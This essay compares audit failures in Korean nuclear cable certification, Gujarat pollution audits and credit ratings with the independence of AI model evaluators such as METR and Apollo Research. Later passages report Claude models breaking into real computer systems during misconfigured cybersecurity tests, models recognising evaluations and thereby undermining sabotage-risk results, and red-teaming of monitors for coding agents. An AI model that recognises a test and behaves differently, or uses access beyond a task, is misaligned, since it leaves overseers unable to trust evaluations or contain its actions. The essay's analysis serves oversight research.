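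A tester that has too much work or lacks the right equipment may subcontract some of the work. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting and joint teams where no single auditor has all the necessary expertise. In Korea, subcontracting made both the fraud and its discovery easier, because Saehan TEP could rewrite the findings of its subcontractor, RCM, but couldn't change RCM's own copy.

In AI auditing, the same arrangement would be safer if the specialist could publish its own findings or send them directly to the people who rely on them. If the specialist can report only to the lead auditor, the lead auditor can soften the findings, as Saehan TEP did, and readers may not know that a specialist took part.

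### A tester too scarce to suspend

The threat of withdrawing accreditation works only if the accrediting body can carry it out without causing too much disruption. In 2020, only one body could run flame tests. If KoFONS had withdrawn that body's accreditation, Korean suppliers would have had to go abroad or wait for a replacement. Suspending one of the 25 seismic analysis firms would have caused much less trouble.

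From 2016 to 2019 the foundation's inspectors recorded 262 failures to follow the rules, and by 2019 they were finding about three per tester a year. More than half concerned the quality programme, often because a document or test condition did not match the tester's registered procedure. Another fifth concerned test facilities, including problems with calibration. KoFONS cancelled one accreditation in these four years, and Cho and Shim report that the reason was unrelated to the body's testing.

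It is plausible that KoFONS spared some testers because they were scarce, but these figures do not prove it. Most of the failures seem too minor to justify a cancellation, and a full review of qualification reports in 2017 found no forgeries. A better test would be whether KoFONS treated the rare steam and flame laboratories more gently than the common seismic firms, but Cho and Shim do not break down the inspections this way.

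No public body accredits AI evaluators, so nobody can suspend one across the industry. The company being evaluated holds most of the power to remove an evaluator. Gyges objects that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it.

But scarcity also gives METR some protection. If Anthropic removed it after an unwelcome finding, the public would notice, and Anthropic would have few equally credible replacements. A developer with thirty respected evaluators to choose from could quietly let a contract lapse. METR published its partial disagreement with Anthropic on 5 November, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with METR eleven days later, so the disagreement evidently did not put off the other large client. This is only one case, though, and the disagreement was mild.

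### When testers compete for clients

Car inspections offer the clearest evidence that more testers can produce worse tests. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 inspection stations in New York State. Car owners choose the station and want to pass. Because state rules limit the price, a station can win more customers by being lenient than by charging less.

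Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer after failing the customer's car. New stations appeared to use leniency to get into the market. The study is observational, and stations do not choose their locations at random, but the loss of customers after a failed test supports the explanation that honest stations lose business, especially where customers can easily go elsewhere.

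Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found something similar in finance. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated the rating of corporate bonds, which the bonds' issuers usually pay for, when Fitch grew into a serious third competitor. As Fitch's share rose, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings matched the bonds' market yields less closely and predicted default less accurately. If two equal agencies become three, the index falls from 5,000 to about 3,333, so a less concentrated market seems to have given investors worse information.

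The finding is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no link between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after controlling for lasting differences between industries. Fitch may have grown most in industries that had high ratings for other reasons. The emissions study is therefore the stronger of the two, though a car inspection is less like an AI audit than a credit rating is. An inspection takes a few minutes, and few people other than the owner care which station did it. Investors and journalists care who assessed a frontier model, and a well-known evaluator has a reputation to lose.

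Even so, AI developers choose who tests them, and the same arrangement did the damage in New York. METR has said that it takes no money from frontier developers, and Transluce is doing its pilot without payment, but both need developers to grant them access. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for favourable auditors. As long as each contract is negotiated separately, a new evaluator could win work by accepting wider redactions or a narrower subject. In its principles for outside assessors, OpenAI already asks for time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A short delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but evaluators in a crowded market could also compete by offering longer delays.

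JS Cable had this kind of choice, and more Korean laboratories might only have made it easier to find a willing one.

### Which shortage does harm

A low number of testing firms is therefore a poor warning sign by itself. The harm comes from having too few people who have seen the evidence on a particular question and are free to report it. In the cable case, more laboratories would have helped only if they had received the original data or if someone other than JS Cable had supplied their samples.

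An AI company could reduce this shortage considerably by giving two evaluators the same evidence, provided it could not replace whichever one was stricter. Adding five evaluators would not reduce it if each had a different subject. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI helps a little, because the full, unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will see what the public cannot. However, the committee belongs to the organisation that controls OpenAI, so it is not a second outside assessor.

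The lack of a replacement also does harm, but for a different reason. Any punishment of the tester hurts the people who depend on its tests. South Korea could ease that shortage with a second flame laboratory, even if suppliers rarely used it. Training more qualified evaluators would do the same in AI, but the emissions study gives a reason not to let developers alone decide which evaluators get the work.

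## Who chooses and pays the tester

A company that needs an audit usually picks the auditor and pays for the work. The economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no audit market that worked differently. The arrangement is practical because the company has a reason to pay. But an auditor who reports a failure may lose the next job to someone who would have reported a pass.

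In the Korean cable case, everyone who handled the report stood to gain if the cable passed. JS Cable would make a sale, Saehan TEP would keep a client, KEPCO E&C would stay on good terms with the operator, and KHNP could keep building its reactors. An honest report that the cable had failed would have benefited people living near the plants, and perhaps rival cable makers, but none of them saw the report.

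KHNP had a reason to want the truth about the cable, which eventually cost it far more than a delay in 2008 would have. But the people who approve a bad cable may have changed jobs by the time the company loses money on it. By 2013 the manager whom prosecutors suspected of approving this one had become a senior executive of the parent company.

The regulator's experts at KINS should have been the readers with nothing to gain from a pass. Opponents of nuclear power disputed this, telling The New York Times in August 2013 that KINS got 60% of its annual budget from KHNP, according to *South Korea's corrupt and dangerous nuclear industry* (Green, 2019). The figure doesn't prove that KINS was lenient, because many regulators are funded by fees from the industry they oversee. KHNP's leverage depended on whether it could cut the payment after an unwelcome finding. If the law fixed the amount, KHNP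 had little leverage, however large its share of the budget.

### Why reputation is supposed to help

The usual defence of this arrangement is that testers have a reputation to protect. A test report is worth buying only if its readers believe it, so a tester caught lying can no longer sell its reports. This works only if readers eventually find out whether a report was right and their opinion affects who gets the next job.

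Neither condition held for the cable. Its weakness would have shown only in an accident, and most reactors never have one, so a bad cable could serve for 40 years without anyone noticing. The maker chose the tester, and the buyer, whose opinion should have counted, also wanted the cable to pass.

Where clients want leniency, a tester can even profit from being known for it, as the car inspection stations in New York did. Duflo and colleagues cite a more direct test of whether the payer matters, a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. One agency charged the companies and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Because the companies were the same, the gap can't be due to one agency having better clients.

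Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better where there are few auditors, which fits the finding that leniency grew with competition. But they add that in the United States, reporting did not stay reliable without a regulator, even in very concentrated markets.

### When forgery pays

If reputation does not stop a company from forging a report, punishment might. A simple model treats forgery as a gamble. Call the gain from a forged report G, the chance of detection p, and the penalty F. Forgery pays when

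G > p × F

In 2014 South Korea introduced a surcharge of up to three times the profit from an offence. If that were the only sanction, F would be at most 3G. Forgery would then be profitable whenever G > p × 3G, which means a chance of detection below one third. If the company also had to hand back the profit, the maximum penalty would be 4G and the threshold would fall to one quarter.

The surcharge is capped at three times the profit, though. If a court or ministry charged half that, forgery would be profitable unless at least two forgers in three were caught. Delay also weakens the surcharge. The cable fraud lasted about five years, and for a company that borrows at 10% a year, a penalty due in five years costs only 62% as much as one due today. Even with the full surcharge, that delay raises the share of forgers who must be caught from 33% to 54%.

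Suppliers that falsify documents also face bans on bidding. The government promised to lengthen the ban from one year to ten, but KHNP imposed only six months, according to the New York Times report that Green cites. That report dates from August 2013, so the longer ban may not yet have applied, but six months is still shorter than the old one-year ban.

The table shows how much the length of the ban matters if a supplier's yearly profit from KHNP equals its gain from the forgery. It doesn't account for delay.

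| Sanction | Penalty as a multiple of the gain | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Half the maximum surcharge | 1.5 | 67% |
| Full surcharge | 3 | 33% |
| Full surcharge and six-month ban | 3.5 | 29% |
| Full surcharge and one-year ban | 4 | 25% |
| Full surcharge and ten-year ban | 13 | 8% |

A ten-year ban would deter most suppliers even if investigators caught only one forger in ten. But it deters only companies that expect to be in business for ten years. JS Cable was in liquidation by February 2014, and a company close to bankruptcy has little to lose from a ban or a surcharge.

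Prison punishes individuals rather than companies. Courts sentenced 68 people to a total of 253 years for bribery, collusion and forgery in the wider scandal, an average of nearly four years each. An employee who alters a report does not collect the company's profit, and the personal gain may be a bribe, a bonus or keeping the job, so a few years in prison can outweigh it even when detection is unlikely. Dismissal was a weaker threat than it seemed, because KEPCO E&C rehired some of the officials it had dismissed over the scandal, according to a 2014 parliamentary audit.

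All these penalties depend on detection, which was rare for a long time. KINS found 62 equipment qualification documents that had been falsified between 1996 and 2012, according to WISE (2020), the group that publishes Nuclear Monitor. The oldest had therefore gone undetected for about 16 years. KINS could not establish whether another 53 qualification reports were genuine, and anyone who had forged one of those would probably never be penalized.

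The operator, KHNP, has different incentives. The regulator still fines it regularly, though mostly for matters other than forgery. Over one five-year period, KHNP paid 37.45 billion won for 41 violations, or 95% of all fines and penalties for Nuclear Safety Act violations (Asia Business Daily's *95% of Fines and Penalties for Nuclear Safety Act Violations*). In December 2025 the regulator fined it another 10.45 billion won, mostly for anchors that did not meet technical standards at six reactors (Asia Business Daily's *Nuclear Safety Committee Imposes 10.45 Billion Won Fine on KHNP* (2025)).

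These sums are far smaller than the cost of the shutdowns after the forgeries came to light. The parliamentary audit put that cost at 10 trillion won, nearly a thousand times the 2025 fine. The threat of a shutdown gives the operator a strong reason to check a part before it goes into a reactor, but also a reason not to check it afterwards. KHNP reported the forged certificates in 2012, but only after an outsider had tipped it off and keeping quiet had become riskier.

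A tester can also cheat by skipping work, without forging anything. In 2014 the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy checked six state-run testing bodies and found that 24 companies had presented 39 fabricated certificates. The testers had missed the fabrications because they skipped a required second test, according to a Korea Times editorial that Green quotes. State ownership had not given them enough reason to run it.

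### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether changing these incentives makes auditors more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the High Court set up a system of pollution audits in 1996. Each plant with a high potential to pollute hired an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board.

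The rules were strict on paper. The board recertified the audit teams every two years, nobody could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. A plant that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

Plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often did not take all the measurements they reported. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

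All 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat entered a two-year experiment. For 240 of them the old system continued. For the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers and the board changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. This covered the cost of an average audit and a modest profit.
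- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. The auditors there did not know this might happen, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported under each system with the plants' actual emissions.

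| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat dust readings just under the legal limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the dust limit, but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded it. Many auditors had apparently made up a figure just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), which was low enough to pass and high enough to look real. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

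Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant under the new system, so the change was not simply due to honest firms replacing dishonest ones. The Gujarat firms changed their reports when their incentives changed. This is also evidence against a more pessimistic view, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to Bazerman and others, that auditors deeply involved with a client cannot be impartial, however hard they try. It does not refute that view completely, because random assignment had also loosened the firms' ties to the plants.

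Plants under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower than that of the other plants. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

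Nearly all the improvement was at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because more honest reports reduced pollution only where owners expected the board to act on them. The board rarely took severe action against plants that exceeded a limit by less than half, but it threatened or ordered closure in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit.

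### Why nobody knows which part worked

The four changes were introduced together, and 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. In the model, random assignment and central payment reduced the gain from a false report, the repeat readings raised the chance of detection, and the accuracy bonus raised the penalty. Any one of these might have produced the result, or all of them might have been necessary.

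Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and go on inventing figures. Repeat readings would be less effective if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win customers. And an auditor assigned at random but paid the old fee could not afford to do the measurements.

Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, suggest that the bonus and the risk of detection each had some effect. When the bonus began, at the start of the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to old-system plants. Auditors also became more accurate at old-system plants after the colleges had repeated some of their readings there, presumably because the auditors realised that their readings could be checked again. There is no similar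 evidence for random assignment or the central fund, the two changes that took the choice of auditor and the payment away from the plant.

Gujarat's regulator nevertheless adopted random assignment. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that new guidelines required it from 2015, and 3ie, which supported the study, notes that the new scheme cited the study's findings. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the experimental reform cost about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, that its benefits were worth $7,300. They also warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the people who repeated the readings began to collude with the auditors.

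### What AI evaluators accept from developers

AI evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. METR relies mainly on donations from foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its earlier policy was looser. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

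METR does accept many free "tokens", the units of text that developers charge for when people use their models. It uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Barnes wrote that several developers gave METR free access for research even when it was not evaluating their models, and gave this as one reason METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Free tokens matter less than a salary would, since METR could in principle raise money to buy them, but they still save it money.

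Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, and says it generally charges the market rate. It refuses work where the payment depends on the result. Apart from these fees, it takes no grants or investments from organisations whose models it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company cannot take part in evaluating it.

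These rules prevent a developer from buying a particular result, but an evaluator paid the same fee whatever it finds can still expect favorable findings to bring more work. Duflo and colleagues worried more about this hope of another contract than about any single fee.

Apollo Research began with philanthropic money, including a startup grant from Open Philanthropy (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It said demand for its work was growing faster than a non-profit could serve (Apollo Research, 2026). Investors led by 50Y have put money into the company, and philanthropy still supports some of its research. One of its three directors is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first.

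Other evaluators differ in whether they take payment from developers. Anthropic pays Accenture, while Transluce is doing its pilot at OpenAI without payment. Brundage and colleagues write that a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers funds the field as a whole. They list alternatives, such as payment by insurers or from a regulator-managed pool, but recommend none of them yet because there is so little evidence.

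Refusing fees from developers may make an evaluator more independent but leave it with too few people to examine those developers properly. Barnes wrote that hiring was METR's main constraint, that it competed with AI companies for researchers, and that its fundraising limited what it could offer.

Donations can also create conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also finance the charities that support the evaluators. Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less if METR published the full details of a conflict. Bak-Coleman suggests that few people would trust an environmental inspector with similar links to BP and Shell.

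METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Bak-Coleman names no evaluation that a donor influenced, and says the problem is the structure, not anyone's conduct. The objection has some force, because a donor with shares in a developer may prefer reassuring reports. But many of these donors give because they fear a catastrophe, so alarming reports may please them just as much. A donor also has less direct power than a client who can hire a different evaluator next time.

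### Testing monitors and selling one

Apollo Research has a second conflict of interest, which would remain even if it stopped charging for evaluations. It is building Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents (AI systems that write and run software), according to Apollo Research's *From Research to Product*. It also attacks other companies' monitoring systems to find their weaknesses. After a pilot with Anthropic, it did this for OpenAI's Codex auto-review in September 2026. *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering*, a recruitment notice, announces more such attacks with several developers and further work on Apollo Research's own monitors.

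This could bias Apollo Research's findings in either direction. A harsh report on a developer's monitor might make Watcher more attractive, but Apollo also wants to sell to companies that build or use advanced agents and may not want to offend a possible customer. It is also helping OpenAI fix the weaknesses it found, so if it tests the same system again, it will partly be judging its own advice.

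Financial auditors have faced this problem too. Duflo and colleagues note that two American laws, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the later Dodd-Frank Act, restrict the other services that auditors and rating agencies may sell to companies they assess. No such law covers AI evaluators.

Apollo Research says that it keeps its product team separate and that research will keep growing. There is also a good argument for doing both, since people who build monitors know where monitors fail. But the separate teams still share an owner, and Apollo Research's published conflict rules do not mention selling products to the companies it evaluates. Buyers of Watcher and readers of Apollo Research's evaluations would both benefit from knowing which developers are also customers.

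### Access as payment

Only the developer can give an evaluator access to an unreleased model or to internal records, whereas anyone can provide funding. An organisation that exists to publish evidence about such models needs continued access at least as much as it needs a fee. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may therefore feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead the developer to deny them access in future.

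METR describes this pressure in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which presents its study of four companies. METR says the need for strong relationships with the companies affected both the study's design and smaller decisions along the way. It let companies withdraw without public notice until they approved the use of their information. It also set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

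METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question. That may have done no harm, since a careful writer drops weak claims anyway. It would bias the report only if weak claims in a company's favour were held to a lower standard, and METR does not say whether they were. The option for companies to leave quietly is more worrying. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but they would not have known if a fifth had left after seeing its results.

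METR stands by its conclusions and has some grounds to. The companies could remove their own confidential information but had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR also volunteered these details, which an evaluator mainly concerned with pleasing its clients would not have done.

Penalties like Korea's would do little to counter this kind of pressure. Investigators proved the cable fraud by comparing a false report with the original. When an evaluator chooses milder words, there is usually no original to compare, and the evaluator may sincerely believe the milder words are more accurate. The chance of detection is then close to zero, and in the model no penalty, however large, deters anyone. The remaining option is to reduce what the evaluator gains from the milder wording.

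The Gujarat reform reduced what auditors gained from false reports by paying them from a central fund and assigning them to plants. METR's donors play a similar role to that fund, because developers do not pay METR's staff. But a Gujarat plant could not refuse its assigned auditor and faced closure if it filed no report, whereas an AI developer can decline to invite an evaluator back. Anthropic has given up its veto over what METR publishes, which protects each report but does not guarantee METR access for the next one. Only a binding commitment or a legal duty, perhaps as a condition of a licence, could guarantee that access.

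Random assignment would be harder to copy because it needs several auditors who can do the same job, and AI evaluators are few and specialised. They also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor has to invest in understanding a client. That would give an AI evaluator time to become useful, and it would not have to worry every few months about whether the developer will let it stay.

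## Checking whether a certificate is true

A buyer who doubts a certificate can ask four separate questions about it:

- Did the organisation named on the document issue it?
- Do the results in it match the original data?
- Did the laboratory do the test properly?
- Is the tested item the same as the one in use?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. A laboratory can issue a genuine report full of invented figures. It can also test a sample honestly and correctly, and the factory can still ship something different.

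| Question | How to find out | The Korean cable report |
|---|---|---|
| Who issued it? | Ask the organisation | Saehan TEP did, but RCM had not issued the accident results in the form shown |
| Does it match the data? | Compare it with the laboratory's own records | No |
| Was the test sound? | Read how the laboratory prepared and treated each sample | Not for two of the three passes |
| Is it the same item? | Trace the batch, or test a piece from the plant | Apparently yes |

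The last answer is no comfort, because later tests confirmed that the cable itself was faulty.

An investigator can e-mail the issuer to ask whether it issued a certificate, but judging the test behind it requires an engineer and the full laboratory record. South Korea had to decide how thoroughly to check nearly 300,000 documents.

### The recheck

After a series of anonymous reports, the regulator ordered KHNP to examine all the relevant quality documents from its suppliers, for reactors in operation and under construction. *Korean Industry Perspective on CFSIs* (Chang, 2014), a presentation on counterfeit, fraudulent and suspect items by a member of the regulator's expert body KINS, describes the process. KHNP, the regulator and the national audit board agreed on a procedure, KHNP examined the documents, and the regulator then verified a sample itself. KHNP, which had accepted the false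 papers, therefore did most of the rechecking, and the regulator's sample was the main protection against careless or dishonest work.

For working reactors, the recheck covered ordinary test reports from 2003 to 2012 and qualification reports from 1996 onward, since Korean laboratories began qualification testing that year. For new reactors, it covered the whole construction period. The recheck began with documents from Korean testers.

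To check an ordinary test report, investigators visited the Korean laboratory that had issued it. To check a Korean qualification report, they compared it with the raw test data or other evidence of the test. They contacted foreign laboratories by letter or e-mail or visited them, and in some cases compared a qualification report with an original that the laboratory sent.

By June 2014 KHNP and the regulator had these results for goods from Korean suppliers. They had started on foreign suppliers only that February.

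| Documents | Examined | False | Untraceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test reports, working reactors | 21,681 | 247 (1.1%) | 408 (1.9%) |
| Test reports, new reactors | 268,302 | 1,867 (0.7%) | 3,000 (1.1%) |
| Qualification reports, working reactors | 1,031 | 30 (2.9%) | 7 (0.7%) |
| Qualification reports, new reactors | 1,668 | 32 (1.9%) | 46 (2.8%) |

Altogether, 2,114 of 289,983 test reports (0.7%) and 62 of 2,699 qualification reports (2.3%) were false. The rate was about three times as high for qualification reports, perhaps because suppliers had more reason to cheat on a long and expensive test that their product might fail. But investigators also checked these reports against raw data, which would expose altered results that a visit to the laboratory might miss. These figures aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

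Untraceable documents outnumbered false ones. Laboratories close or throw out old files, so a lost record does not prove forgery. If every untraceable document were false, though, the rates would rise to 1.9% for test reports and 4.3% for qualification reports. For both groups, the regulator reviewed whether the parts still worked and what KHNP would do about them. Green (2017), in *South Korea's 'nuclear mafia'*, cites KINS for a total of more than 7,500 replaced parts.

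Published totals for the forgeries differ slightly. KINS gave 2,114, but Cho and Shim report that the regulator announced 2,134 in 2015. Both figures refer to the same 289,983 documents, so investigators had probably found 20 more forgeries by then. Neither total includes the 62 qualification reports. Some accounts give only the 247 false reports for working reactors, which makes the problem look much smaller.

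Of those 247, Chang classes 105 as reused old reports, 71 as "arbitrary issue", 66 as forged results and five as other types. Chang does not define the categories, but "arbitrary issue" presumably means a report with no test behind it. If so, asking a laboratory "Is this your document?" would have exposed fewer than a third of the forgeries. The laboratory would truthfully say yes to an old report that a supplier had attached to new goods. Asking the laboratory for its own copy of the report on that particular delivery would be better, and would also reveal results that the supplier had altered.

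### How many documents to check

A regulator that cannot check everything can draw a random sample. If a fraction f of the documents is false and an inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one forgery is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The regulator's 2015 total gives f = 0.74%. At that rate, the inspector would have a 52% chance of finding a forgery by checking 100 documents and an 89% chance by checking 300. To reach 95%, the inspector would need to check a little over 400. Among qualification reports, 2.3% of which were false, checking 100 would give a 90% chance.

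The formula assumes that the inspector recognises every forgery in the sample. If the inspector recognises only a share s of them, f becomes s × f.

| Share of forgeries that a check exposes | 100 documents | 300 documents |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 89% |
| Half | 31% | 67% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row applies when the laboratory took part in the fraud and the inspector only asks it for confirmation. Checking more documents this way does not help.

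A sample is also much better at showing that forgery exists than at finding a particular forgery. A random sample of 300 of the 2,699 qualification reports would almost certainly include some of the 62 false ones, but any single report, such as the cable's, would have only an 11% chance of being in the sample. Sampling therefore suited the regulator, which wanted to know whether KHNP had done its recheck properly. KHNP itself had to check every document, because one false report could concern the part that mattered in an accident.

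### Skipped tests and false bearings

In June 2014, the energy ministry announced the results of its audit of six testing laboratories. The laboratories had skipped a required second test and made up results, according to Eco-Business' *Audit finds fake certificates for parts in nuclear plants*. The ministry also found seven fabricated certificates for reactor parts from four suppliers. The parts were safety-related, but KHNP could replace them without stopping a reactor. The laboratories faced suspensions of up to three months.

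An investigator who visited such a laboratory could find a file that matched the certificate, because the same people had written both. The recheck relied on visits for ordinary test reports, so 0.7% is better read as a minimum.

A different weakness, which came to light in October 2025, was that KHNP's inspections had covered only matters such as dimensions and materials, so a good counterfeit could pass. Asia Business Daily's *One in Four KHNP Nuclear Plant Bearings Found to Be Counterfeit* reports that KHNP had found 718 counterfeit bearings at four of its five plants, about a quarter of the bearings in its highest safety grade. The figures came from KHNP's submission to Cho Incheol, a member of parliament. KHNP staff discovered the fakes while looking for the cause of abnormal temperatures in equipment.

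Twelve years after the cable scandal, and with accredited testers in place, KHNP still had trouble establishing that the part it had received was the one described in the documents. Bearing faults show up in daily use, but daily use doesn't reveal whether a cable would survive an accident.

### The same questions about an AI evaluation

It is usually easy to find out whether an AI evaluator issued a report, but harder to know who chose the words. METR publishes on its own website, where anyone can compare its text with a developer's quotation. In September 2026 METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic was about to release. METR drafted the text, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final version, which Anthropic printed in its system card. Readers cannot tell which phrases, if any, came from Anthropic.

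The summary also covers less than a reader might assume from METR's name. METR tested the model's capabilities on five tasks, over ten business days of remote access, to judge how far the model might speed up AI research. It did not check whether Anthropic had kept to the thresholds in its own policies or whether the model had any particular alignment properties (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developers intend). Such a summary can mislead without being falsified if a customer reads "METR evaluated this model" as "METR found this model safe".

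**Matching the data.** Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026), which had seen non-public material, found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The survey was small enough for one answer to matter, but METR thought its size and wording made the results weak evidence anyway. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do such research.

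This fault was much smaller than the one in the cable report, where the conclusion was also false. But the same kind of access revealed both. A reviewer with only the published summary could not have noticed that an answer was missing.

Preparing the raw records for an outsider can expose mistakes before the outsider reads them. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found a fourth in August, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed and that it came across while assembling files for METR.

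Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other case as serious. The Korean regulator could check KHNP's result with a random sample, but outsiders cannot check Anthropic's that way because such incidents are too rare. Even a sample of a million transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of containing any of the four known incidents. An auditor therefore has to examine the search method, including how well Claude judges the behaviour of other Claude models. The auditor could, for example, hide known incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

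The same incidents began with a test that was not set up properly. An outside partner had built the exercises, which told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had given it a real one. Someone who read only the scores would have had no reason to suspect this.

Unlike a cable, an AI model can also undermine a test by recognising it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and named this as its main disagreement, since it could weaken the reassuring results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Complete and honest logs do not remove this doubt, because an evaluator can issue the report, copy the data correctly and follow the protocol, and still measure the wrong behaviour.

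Cable inspectors at least have a standard that defines a proper test. Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature because they do not yet make structured, standardised claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute. Anthropic's risk report sets out numbered claims, but many use words such as "unlikely" and "low", so two careful reviewers could read the same evidence and disagree about whether a claim is true.

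**Testing the version in use.** In the cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic ran its models without the safeguards included in the released versions. This is standard practice, and it makes sense if the purpose is to learn what a model could do for someone who got around the safeguards. But the results are for a version that ordinary customers never use.

A review can also be out of date by the time it is published. Anthropic's August report covered the models it had on 15 July. METR published its reviews of that report in October and November, by which time it had tested the newer Opus 5.5. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions change.

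### When the evidence is blacked out

Redactions prevent readers from comparing a report with its data, even when the company has nothing to hide. To address this, METR negotiates the right to disclose whether a company redacted anything and whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material. In its study of four developers, METR could state that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

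That statement is reassuring only when little is missing. In METR's November assessment of research at Anthropic, most of the best evidence was missing, and METR adds that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing the secret information. Readers then have to rely almost entirely on METR's word.

Small differences in wording between a public and a private version can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, Anthropic put the effect at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but it left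 out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was about it.

A reviewer who sees the unredacted version of a report can judge whether the omissions matter. Anthropic shared the unredacted text and other materials for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The public still has to rely on the judgement of others, but these now include the reviewer as well as the company.

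### What each level of assurance can establish

The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose are a way of telling readers how much an auditor was able to check.

| Level | Basis of the audit | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly information from the company; conclusions mainly about one system | The best existing practice; recommended as a minimum for frontier AI |
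| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a look at the company as a whole | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions, and wider coverage of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

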